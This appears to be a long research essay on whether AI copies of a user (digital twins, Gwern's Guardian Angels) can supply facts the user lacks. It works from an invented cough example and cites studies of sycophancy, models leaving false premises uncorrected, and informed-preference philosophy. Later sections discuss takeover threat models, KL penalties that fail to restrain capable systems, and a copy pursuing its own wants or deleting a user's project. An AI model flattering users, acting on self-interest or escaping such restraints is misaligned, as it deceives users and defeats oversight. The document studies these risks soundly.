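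Post-training explains part of the recovery, which fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion. At a given level of general ability, models with post-training did substantially better than models without it. But models without it also improved as they grew, which is evidence against the view that imitation must reproduce the errors in its data. A likely reason is that the web contains writing by pharmacists as well as patients. A good enough predictor can infer from how a question appears on the page that a well-informed answer will follow. A mailbox of sent emails has only one author, so it contains no better-informed writer for the model to predict.

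Even with post-training, models fail to challenge many false assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions that assumed the claim was true to varying degrees. The 2025 models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. They did worst when the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, failing to challenge 37% to 70%.

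### Does the copy reveal what the model learned earlier?

The premise about training describes an ideal copy. A real imitation model starts as a general model whose pre-training data probably included many leaflets on ACE inhibitors, and training on a few hundred emails about pollen is unlikely to erase what it learned from them. Such a model might mention the tablets while otherwise sounding like her. This is an objection to the argument, because imitation could then help her by being slightly incomplete.

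Knowledge that a model already has probably survives fine-tuning on a person's texts. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) fine-tuned small language models on the text collections of individual people, then tested the models on general-knowledge questions that those people had also answered. The researchers chose a starting model that knew less than their participants, because knowledge already in a model's weights "can hardly be removed again". Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points, but the models still scored below the participants.

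Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's factual knowledge and reasoning. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding, the "Student Data Paradox", that this happens when models are trained on students' dialogue. But that decline is general. To copy the woman perfectly, a model would have to lose its knowledge of the link between her tablets and her cough while keeping everything she does know.

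Digital twins clearly retain the underlying model's knowledge. When Peng and colleagues asked them questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented. The twins also behaved more rationally in other ways, such as not showing the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option to a menu makes a similar but better option more popular. These twins used profile prompting, but a version of the model fine-tuned on participants' data did not perform better overall.

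Researchers who simulate students face the same problem. A simulated student is useful for testing a tutoring program only if it makes the mistakes a real student would make. *StudentSim* (2026) describes the "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to act as a partly informed learner writes fluent but unreliable student text, because its usual reasoning and helpfulness override the instructions. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" and studies how it recurs in both single questions and longer conversations. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), simulated students gave up their misconceptions at similarly high rates whether the feedback addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one or only said that the answer was wrong. Any correction seems to have prompted the model to solve the problem again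 from its own knowledge.

This suggests that a copy of the woman might well reveal something she doesn't know, though how often is hard to say because models vary so much. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which the model's input contains a fact that its character cannot perceive, such as something said out of earshot. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. In 11 open-weight models, characters used information spoken in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing. For inaudible speech, the figure was 72 points. One character, asked about a conversation it could not have heard, reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive.

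Stronger models rarely used the hidden fact. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used it at most 1 percentage point more often than guessing would explain, and two of the other three proprietary models stayed below 10 points. But small changes to the input format could undo this. Rearranging the scene and rewording the instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure from 0 to 21 points. Relying on a copy of the user to reveal a useful fact therefore means relying on an error that the best models seldom make and that may depend on the prompt's layout.

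In Zhang's scenes the hidden fact is in the model's input, whereas the side effect would be in the model's weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, studied knowledge in the weights. They had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure but real products, ingredients and organizations. They gave each real item an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a real supplement. When the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of a real item, the respondent never claimed to know it, in 96 questions to each of two models. The ratings followed the prompt less closely. On a seven-point scale, real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins. When the question was about safety, household chemicals with a documented hazard scored 0.57 points lower than their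 twins.

These effects are small, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sound of the names may account for part of them. By comparison, a respondent playing an expert separated the good items from the bad by at least 2.8 points. Still, the pattern matters for a delegate. A copy of the woman that shops for her might be slightly less likely to choose a hazardous cleaning product, yet not tell her about the hazard. She would benefit a little from the fact without learning it, so she could not use it the next time she shopped on her own.

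The leak can also run the other way, from the user's beliefs into an assistant's answers. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave assistants their users' past conversations. The assistants sometimes fitted their answers to this history and got factual questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. The researchers then had small language models play learners and ask larger models for help with questions they could not answer alone. Learners with a personalized teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those with an ordinary one. Because the learners were not people, this figure is only suggestive for human users.

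The premise about training is therefore true of a perfect imitation of the user, but only partly true of the copies that people can build today. Those copies retain knowledge that their users lack, and it sometimes shows in what they write. The training loss penalizes this as an error, and researchers who build simulators are working to remove it. Developers could instead give the copy more knowledge on purpose, but it would then be a copy of someone other than the actual user.

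### How much help consists of missing facts?

A fact has value only if it could change the best choice. If the woman wants a note declining a dinner invitation, nothing a pharmacist knows is relevant, and the information gap is zero. The gap is also small when the fact would rarely change the best choice. If the medicine in the invented example were to blame in only 5% of cases, the perfect copy would score 0.86, the best choice without the fact 0.95, and the best choice with it 1.00. The information gap would be 0.05 and the inconsistency 0.09, so these people would lose more by choosing inconsistently than by lacking the fact. A model that always made their usual choice would be worth having, even if it gave them no new information.

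The argument is weak when people use a language model to save time on work such as drafting or summarizing, where they supply the content. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of ChatGPT queries ask for information or advice, and much of the other half is presumably this kind of work. An imitation model can do a good deal of it, as Panza did with email.

The premise about help applies very widely in the half that is asking. People who ask a question usually lack the answer, and so would a perfect copy of them. If the woman asked a copy of herself how long loratadine takes to work, it could offer only her own guess. She knows that she needs that answer and can look it up elsewhere. The side effect is a harder case because she doesn't know there is anything to ask.

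A user can also ask for help with a task that rests on a mistake. The woman might ask for a message to her pharmacy ordering more cetirizine for her allergy, when the allergy diagnosis itself is doubtful. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on requests like this. They wrote 300 false claims and presented each one both alone and inside a routine task, with some background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99% to 68%, and that of Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight, fell from 99% to 80%.

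The models had detected the errors. In one of the smaller ones, Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of a false claim was almost the same whether or not the model went on to correct it, and the model assigned the claim's words about the same low probability in both conditions. The models left errors uncorrected partly because the tasks discouraged comments. But users often want only the draft, and they don't know which of their drafts contain a mistake. None of these models was imitating its user, so training a model to be an assistant does not guarantee that it will point out errors, although it removes the penalty for doing so.

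It is difficult to measure how often the best help is a fact the user didn't think to ask for, but *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough figure for medicine. The researchers searched 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In 1,103 of them, or about 3%, they found that the clinician corrected a false or unsafe assumption and answered a different question from the one the patient asked. This is probably an undercount. The researchers discarded exchanges that relied on missing context, and a physician who checked 60 exchanges their method had passed over found one more such case. Their definition also excludes clinicians who supplied an unrequested fact and answered the original question as well.

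One question in thirty is not many, but some of these patients were in danger. In one case, based on a real exchange, a 67-year-old woman on insulin asked how to remove a splinter from a toe that had turned red. She needed someone to examine the foot urgently, because infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes. GPT-5's response included a warning about this but still explained how to deal with the splinter.

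That was typical. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers, but in 73% it also gave advice based on that assumption. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Even when Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions, Claude still went along with them in 33% of cases. Physicians also read ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. Such an answer to the woman with the cough would mention her tablets in one line of a long comparison of antihistamines.

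## Could the copy be the user, but better?

Most people who want a digital twin want one that is better than they are. Gwern's Guardian Angels proposal makes the strongest case for imitation partly because its goal is a copy that improves on the user. A good Guardian Angel produces work that makes its user think "that is what I would have said---but better". If "better" can include knowing things the user doesn't know, a copy of the woman with the cough could mention her tablets, and the argument from the information gap would fail. Whether "better" can include such knowledge depends on where the improvement comes from.

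### How a Guardian Angel would learn

Gwern would start from a general model that can write as many different people, because a chatbot's fixed personality interferes with imitating anyone else. The model would train on everything the user has written and keep training as the user works, through a technique called dynamic evaluation, which updates the weights on each new piece of text soon after the model has tried to predict it. If the woman corrects a draft on Monday, the model has learned from the correction by Tuesday. An ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed, so Gwern regards time spent correcting one as wasted. Constant training can make a model forget older skills, but Gwern expects that mixing in a little general text will prevent this. The training would make a Guardian Angel at least three times as expensive to run as an ordinary model of the same size.

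Gwern accepts that a recording of someone's daily life soon stops being informative, since people seldom do unusual things or write down what they think about strange hypothetical choices. A Guardian Angel therefore asks questions. Several versions of the model each predict the user's answer, and where they disagree, the system asks the user and trains on the reply. Gwern already uses a similar prompt, which has a model brainstorm questions, write several possible answers to each, and ask only the most interesting question. Gwern expects frequent questions at first, then a few hard ones a day.

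This resembles DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the learner acts, a teacher shows what they would have done in the same situations, and the learner adds those answers to its training data. The new answers fill a gap in old emails, which cover only the situations the user happened to meet. Gwern expects errors to fall quickly because the user "provides the correct answer" each time.

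Users usually know the answer on matters of taste and value. The woman knows best whether she would rather cough or be drowsy. But if the system asks her whether to order cetirizine, she will say yes, and the system will train on that answer. It probably won't even ask, because all the versions of the model agree that she will blame the pollen. Confident mistakes are easy to predict, so a system that asks only about what it cannot predict will tend to leave them uncorrected. A doctor would ask when she started the tablets, even if the answer was easy to guess, because it bears on the cause. The question might also make her wonder about the tablets herself, but a system built to predict her has no particular reason to ask it.

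Gwern also argues that if a model captures the user's personality, values and preferences, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself". A hired agent may have other interests, and Gwern thinks that chatbots serve the companies that own them. A copy of the woman has no reason to steer her towards an expensive brand. This is a real advantage, but trusting the copy's motives doesn't make its beliefs correct, and it shares the woman's mistake about the pollen.

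### Removing inconsistency

People judge the same case differently on different days because they are tired, bored or distracted. A copy that left out this variation might beat the original, and psychologists tested this idea long before language models. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The psychologists had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic. Goldberg modelled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores, with the weights chosen to predict those ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the models.

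| Source of the rating | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula derived from actual diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |

Goldberg's typical model was slightly more accurate than the person it copied. The result also held when he built the models from a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles found that replacing judges with models of them improved accuracy on average.

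Goldberg used an equation that shows where the gain comes from and why it is small:

accuracy of the person = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is 1 if the psychologist weighs the scores as well as anyone could. C measures what the psychologist gets right that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. The model's correlation with the diagnosis is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's first term is only 0.24, because it is also multiplied by Rₛ to account for inconsistency, and the second term adds back about 0.05.

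With perfect weights, the score would be 0.46. The typical psychologist fell 0.18 short of that, and the model recovered 0.03 of the gap. The other 0.15 remained because the psychologists weighed the scores badly and the model copied their weights. To correct the weights, the psychologists would have had to learn how the scores relate to real diagnoses, which they didn't know.

Even the small gain may have little to do with the person being copied. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that on this same problem, sums with random weights scored 0.30 on average, provided each weight had the right sign. A model of a trained clinician scored hardly better. Much of the benefit seems to come from applying any sensible rule consistently.

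A language model can get a similar benefit by always giving the user's most likely answer, which is still recognizably imitation. In the invented cough example, this recovered the 0.04 lost to inconsistency but did not narrow the information gap.

A better imitation might lose even this benefit. Goldberg's models were too simple to learn when a psychologist was tired, but a language model given the time of every email might learn to copy the careless decisions the woman makes after midnight.

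### Averaging opinions

The average of all 29 psychologists did better still, because their errors partly cancelled out. How much two opinions gain from averaging depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose two estimates are each right on average, their errors have the same variance s², and the correlation between the errors is r. The variance of the error in their average is

(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

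Averaging the user's estimate with that of an independent adviser, whose errors are uncorrelated with the user's (r = 0), halves the variance, but averaging it with that of a perfect copy, which makes every error the user makes (r = 1), leaves the variance at s², so the second opinion doesn't reduce the error.

For example, the woman might estimate the cost of a new kitchen with a typical error of £4,000. Averaging her estimate with one from an equally good, independent adviser reduces the typical error to about £2,800. If the adviser's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers, the typical error falls only to about £3,800. The formula also leaves out any error that both make every time. If she and her copy always forget to budget for the electrician, averaging their estimates can't correct the omission.

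But a copy could make a new guess, as the user might on another day, rather than repeat the same one. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in people in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

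A copy could guess a thousand times instead of twice, but the returns diminish quickly. With n guesses, the variance of the average is s²[r + (1 − r)/n], which never falls below rs². If r, the correlation between guesses, is 0.8, at least 80% of a single guess's variance always remains. Averaging a copy's guesses is another way to remove inconsistency, but it is still imitation and cannot correct what the user gets wrong every time. In the invented cough example, a thousand copies of the woman would recommend antihistamines about nine hundred times.

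### More time, search and an AI helper

Gwern thinks language models write badly largely because too little work goes into each piece. Gwern's remedy is to have the model collect useful material, brainstorm many possibilities, criticize its draft from the overall theme down to single lines, and revise it repeatedly. Gwern once thought of a writing exercise that explains reinforcement learning to children but lacked the patience to carry it out. Chatbots could do it with suitable prompts. Gwern hopes a Guardian Angel could eventually turn a single sentence, such as one on why pay toilets are not a public good, into an essay fit to publish under Gwern's name.

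This could plausibly produce work that is the user's own but better, because the user supplies the idea and the taste while the model puts in the time. More thought can also reveal consequences of what the user already knows. With a free afternoon, the woman might notice that her cough began soon after she started the tablets. But she would have to read somewhere that ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough, because she couldn't work that out just by thinking.

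Search can provide such facts and begin to close the information gap, but a faithful copy also searches as its user would. The woman would look up the best antihistamine for a dry cough, and her copy would do the same a hundred times faster. The copy might come across the side effect by luck, and its chances improve the more it reads. Gwern warns that a frozen model's flaws limit how much it gains from additional search, and flaws copied from the user presumably have the same effect. A search that starts from the common causes of a dry cough would find the answer in minutes, but to run it, the copy would have to stop imitating how she looks things up.

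A model could instead copy the user working with a capable assistant, as Christiano suggested in "Against mimicry" for tasks that humans do badly. Suppose the woman has spent a year using an assistant that checks her medicines, and has usually called her doctor when it flagged a problem. A model trained on those records learns to take such warnings into account, as she did. This closes the information gap as far as the assistant's knowledge allows. The model still imitates, but it imitates the woman and her assistant together. It keeps some of the safety that makes copying attractive, since it does only what the two of them might have done.

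To help the woman, the assistant has to know something she doesn't. If it is a copy of her that consults another copy, they have more time to think, but neither has a pharmacist's knowledge. One reader of Gwern's proposal objected for a similar reason that a simple imitation objective works against amplifying the user. People and language models are good at different things, and training the model to resemble the person gives up some of that difference. Gwern could reply that the model can still use its general knowledge. That is probably true, but then the improvement comes from that knowledge, and copying the user only determines how the model applies it.

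### Predicting what the user would say after learning a fact

A model of the woman can also predict how she would react to news. If someone adds to its input that her blood pressure tablets can cause a dry cough, the model continues in her voice. It might have her ring the surgery that afternoon, or decide that the cough is mild and that she would rather keep a drug that works. Imitation is useful here because the right response depends partly on her, and a pharmacist who has never met her cannot know it. But current twins may not predict her reaction well, since Peng and colleagues' twins did poorly on situations their profiles didn't cover.

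Someone still has to choose the fact, and the choice can determine the answer. The woman may do nothing if she learns that only about one extra person in 28 gets a cough from the drug, but she will probably ring if she learns that doctors often switch patients to another drug for this reason. Both statements are true. A system that chose whichever fact would change her behaviour most would soon frighten her with rare side effects.

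A better rule is to choose the fact that would improve her decision most. In the notation used earlier for the value of information, the system picks the fact e that maximizes

Σₛ P(s) [U(a(e), s) − U(a₀, s)]

Here a₀ is what the woman would do now, a(e) is what she would do after learning e, s is a possible cause of her cough, and U is how well the act turns out for her given that cause. Her digital twin can predict a₀ and a(e), and what it has learned about her dislikes helps estimate U. It cannot provide P(s), the probability of each cause, because her own estimate of that probability is what needs correcting. P(s) has to come from a model that has medical knowledge and bases its estimates on it.

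This method can close the information gap, but only its last step is pure imitation; choosing the fact is not. A twin could still help with that choice by showing what the user doesn't know. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation (Guardian Angels)*, a response to Gwern, suggests testing a Guardian Angel on recordings of the user's screen. The model would predict which of ten tweets the user clicks on, which parts of a technical paper they read and which concepts they look up. Predicting the lookups requires modeling what the user doesn't understand. A system could then compare the twin with the general model and pick out relevant facts that the general model treats as well established and the twin would never mention.

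That is probably the best use of imitation for giving advice. The comparison would produce a long list, since people also leave out what is too obvious to write down, and the formula would have to sort the side effect from the rest. The system would also need permission to mention the side effect. One of Gwern's principles is that a Guardian Angel must not guide its user, the principal, "in any way which does not derive from the principal themselves". Read strictly, this rules out telling the woman something she never asked about, though a more generous reading allows the warning because it would help stop her cough, which is what she wants. The generous reading requires an account of what she would want if she were better informed, and philosophers have argued about such accounts for decades.

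### Does "with higher quality" hide the hard part?

Gwern describes a Guardian Angel as learning to produce the user's work "but with higher quality". One reader replied that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want them to. The reader thinks that a method for making a model of a person smarter, while keeping it loyal to the original person and not distorting its values, would come close to solving the whole problem, and that the rest would be fairly easy.

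Gwern answers that a Guardian Angel has a more limited job. Its values have to stay close to the user's for only one human lifetime, and it doesn't have to oversee millions of superintelligent systems. When it is unsure, it asks the user. Gwern thinks this could let a system work on its own more than 99% of the time without a general solution to alignment. This defence seems reasonable for essays and errands, since the user can check the result and reject it. It is weaker where the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often where a "better" copy would help most.

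Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend copying more generally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be an obviously bad imitation, while training pushes it towards being a good one. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six opposing arguments, including one from Gwern, who had considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

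Another of the six, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the fact that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to. Some part of the predictor might make these choices with the goal of predicting accurately. It might then realize that it could reach almost any goal more reliably if it first took over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think it could affect the world, because everything it has done has had effects only inside the computation that produces the prediction. It has to understand the outside world to predict people, but assuming that its own choices affect that world would make its picture much more complicated without explaining the past any better. Its goal also ends as soon as the prediction is finished.

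The reply is persuasive for a system that only predicts. One critic noticed a weaker point in Cohen and Hutter's opening argument. No human has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so we have no record of what a human would do with it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* raises a related worry, that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. A Guardian Angel much more capable than its user would be a modest step in that direction.

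The safety argument also covers "better" less well than it covers plain copying. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, studied a common way of trying to have both. Developers reward a model for good results and subtract a penalty for departing from a second model, which only predicts trusted behaviour:

reward − β × KL(improved model ‖ predictive model)

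β sets how heavy the penalty is. Cohen and colleagues showed that it does not reliably restrain a capable system. A careful predictor that meets an unfamiliar situation keeps a little probability for almost any behaviour, since it can't rule much out. Suppose it gives some harmful plan one chance in a million. The KL penalty for following that plan every time is then the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8 nats, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

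Cohen and colleagues' alternative is a system that avoids anything the trusted person might not do, and asks for help when it is unsure. This is a stricter version of Gwern's questions to the user, although nobody can yet compute it exactly. It also illustrates the tradeoff between staying safe and closing the information gap. Search and reward can close the gap that consistency and averaging leave open, but they move the system away from the user's behaviour, which is what made copying safe. Copying a user who has a well-informed assistant is a reasonable compromise, if the assistant is safe. In the woman's case, the safety risk is very small because the copy would depart from her usual behaviour only in one sentence about asking her doctor.

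### Whose wants does the copy have?

Gwern says that a Guardian Angel is allied with its user "by definition", because it shares the user's values and goals. The same reader who objected to "higher quality" denied that sharing these makes it an ally. Many wants refer to the person who has them. Two people who both want to be head of the department have the same want in one sense, but it makes them rivals. A copy trained on the woman's emails learns to write that it wants its own cough to stop, its own savings to grow and its own name on the report. In a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's proposal, a commenter joked that a digital twin might decide the user was an inefficient version of itself who used too many of its tokens.

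For ordinary errands the problem is probably slight. A model that imitates the woman when it orders cetirizine would have it sent to her address, since all her orders went there. The problem becomes more serious if the copy has a budget, runs for months and makes choices about its own upkeep, because her emails contain nothing about how to divide money between her and a model of her. Developers could rewrite the training material so that it is about "the user" instead of "I". That would very likely help, but it would make the copy more like an adviser who knows her well, and the developers would then also have to train it to be loyal.

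Other readers worried about flattery. One had fine-tuned models to match their own behaviour, found the results extremely biased, and concluded that nobody can separate a model that matches someone's desires from a sycophantic one. The same reader imagined an agent that deletes an unfinished project because it correctly predicts that the owner will never finish it, even though the owner still wants it.

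Part of this objection has a fair answer. Chatbots can learn to flatter because people rate flattering answers highly, but a model trained only on someone's writing gets no ratings. If a person criticizes their own drafts harshly, their copy will too. Gwern also treats the time a user spends with a Guardian Angel as a drawback, which removes one commercial reason to please the user.

But a copy can agree with its user too much even if it was not trained to please. It agrees with the woman about the pollen because it has learned her belief, yet to her this sounds like a second opinion. Under the averaging formula, such agreement deserves almost no weight. The name "digital twin" may make matters worse. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, observe that companies market personalized models as faithful replications of a person's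 identity, personality and values. Users who believe this may well take the twin's agreement as a sign that they have thought the matter through.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes a different kind of assistant, which briefs people on the main considerations before a decision, asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. One reader of Gwern's proposal tried something similar by listing the points they wanted a model to challenge them on, and found that it flattered them much less. This method depends on users knowing their own weak points. The woman might have asked a model to stop her from overspending or writing angry emails to her sister, but she would not have thought to ask for an argument about pollen.

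## Preference, informed preference and welfare

The woman with the cough wants a good antihistamine. If she knew that her tablets can cause a cough, she would want someone to challenge her belief that pollen is to blame. An assistant trying to help her could go by what she says, what she chooses, what she prefers, what she would prefer if she were informed, or what benefits her. These five usually agree, so people seldom need to distinguish them.

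What people say they want and what they choose are the easiest preferences to observe, and they often differ. A man might email his colleagues that he loves opera but spend every free evening watching football. The economist John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes people who pretend to have a preference because it seems sophisticated and eventually convince themselves. A model trained on this man's emails would book him opera tickets. Park and colleagues' digital twins had a related weakness, since the interviews helped them predict survey answers but not choices in games with real money.

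A preference is a person's overall ranking of the options, and people sometimes choose against it. Harsanyi discusses a drug user who has decided after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and may even have asked a doctor for help, but still takes it when the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the wish to stop as the man's real preference. A delegate that copied his choices would keep getting him the drug, against that preference.

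Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes it hard to read preferences from them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the formula that AI researchers most often use for this, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is the benefit they expect from it. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it rises, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

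In the invented cough example, people chose antihistamines nine times as often as a new prescription. With β set to 1, the formula puts antihistamines ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Some of these people cough because of their prescribed tablets. If a system is built to assume they know this, it will infer that they would rather cough than change their prescription. If it is built to assume they blame the pollen, it will infer that they want the cough to stop. Both explanations fit the recorded choices equally well, so recording more of the same choices will not show which is correct.

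An informed preference is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, while welfare is how well their life goes for them. The two can differ, as when a mother leaves a job she loves to look after a sick child, knowing exactly what she is giving up. No further fact would change her mind, but her own life may still go worse as a result.

### The gin drinker

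In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gives a much-discussed example of a preference that one fact would change. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams finds it very odd to say that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if the man does drink the petrol, his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, and given that belief he is acting rationally. So the word "reason" can refer to what explains an action or to what counts in favour of it. An imitation model needs only the explanation to predict correctly that the man will pour himself a drink.

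Williams proposes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. Suppose a man wants to drink from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If he wants to drink what is in the bottle, his desire depends on a false belief about its contents, and if he wants to drink gin, drinking from the bottle won't satisfy his desire.

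It follows that people can have reasons they don't know about. The woman has a reason to ask her doctor about the tablets, because she wants the cough to stop and asking might lead to that. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to be fairly close and immediate. Otherwise it is more natural to say they *would* have a reason if they knew. A side effect printed on the leaflet in her bathroom cabinet seems close enough.

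This case favors the defenders of imitation, because helping the drinker doesn't require improving his desires. A model of him can supply his desire for gin, and only the correct belief about what is in the bottle has to come from another source.

Williams ties a person's reasons to what they already care about, or could come to care about by thinking it through. He contrasts this with the case of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, even though Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks it very plausible that all such claims are false. If he is right, an assistant that repeated the family's argument to Owen would not be telling him about a reason he had overlooked.

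In the sense of "reason" that Williams defends, someone who needs a drug has no reason to take it if they have no false beliefs about it and, after thinking carefully, still have no interest in staying healthy. Williams accepts this awkward consequence, but points out that we seldom know anyone is really in that position and usually suspect the person must want to be well at some level. An assistant should be at least as reluctant to conclude from someone's emails that they don't care about their health.

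### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

The philosopher Peter Railton defined what is good for someone in terms of informed preference. In *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk, partly because it is familiar. He is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear liquid would soon make him better and help with his homesickness.

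Railton's method for finding out what is good for Lonnie has four steps:

1. Start with Lonnie as he is, including his wish for milk.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his aims.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's actual condition and circumstances.
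4. Lonnie-Plus considers the dehydration, how unpleasant Lonnie will find the clear liquids, and what will happen if he doesn't drink them. He decides that Lonnie should want clear liquids, or at least act as if he did.

In Railton's terms, Lonnie has an *objective interest* in the clear liquids. For Railton, something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of their objective interests. He adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Each man did what he wanted, so the difference has to come from how well their wants matched their interests.

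The wording of the third step matters because Lonnie-Plus may want quite different things for himself than for Lonnie. Railton points out that someone who already knows everything has no wish to learn more, although the person he is advising may badly need to. The woman's fully informed self would already know what is causing the cough, so she would not ask a doctor, and with a perfect memory she would not need a diary. But she would want the actual woman to see the doctor and keep the diary.

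A model of an improved user can easily produce text that doesn't help the actual user. Developers might train it to write whatever the woman would write if she had complete medical knowledge. It could then produce a confident email telling her surgery that ramipril is causing the cough and asking for a different drug. She would not be able to answer the doctor's first question about that email, or judge whether it was right. She needs a sentence addressed to her, suggesting that she ask about the tablets.

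Gwern's standard for a Guardian Angel, "what I would have said---but better", invites the same mistake, because it describes what an improved version of the user would say. Railton asks what that improved user would want for the user as she is now, and a system that answered his question would be acting as her adviser.

Railton also denies that Lonnie-Plus's opinion makes the clear liquids good for Lonnie. He compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the physics of radioactive decay and might therefore give a certain event a probability of one fifth. The physics makes that probability correct, and the person's opinion does not. Similarly, facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the clear liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognizes this.

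An assistant therefore needs the facts that a perfect version of its user would rely on, but it doesn't have to simulate that person. Many of these facts are personal, such as how much the woman hates being drowsy, and an imitation model can help with them. Simulating the perfect version would also be risky. Railton warns that giving someone so much information may change the wants it was supposed to reveal. A language model may also fill the gaps with its own tendencies, as happened when Toubia and colleagues' twins accepted a risky vaccine that many of the people they imitated refused.

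### Does getting what you want make your life go well?

Railton's account is one attempt to repair the simpler theory that people are better off to the extent that they get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists made this theory dominant because pleasure is hard to measure, while people's choices can reveal how they rank their preferences. The encyclopedia also describes cases that have led philosophers to more complicated versions.

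An angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Satisfying that desire would not be good for him. Adding up satisfied desires over his whole life gives the right answer in this case, but it gives the wrong answer about a drug imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The drug is free, gives no pleasure, creates a strong desire for itself every morning and causes severe suffering if the person misses a dose. Someone who took it every day would satisfy thousands of strong desires and gain nothing. Theorists can avoid this problem by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people don't want to be addicts.

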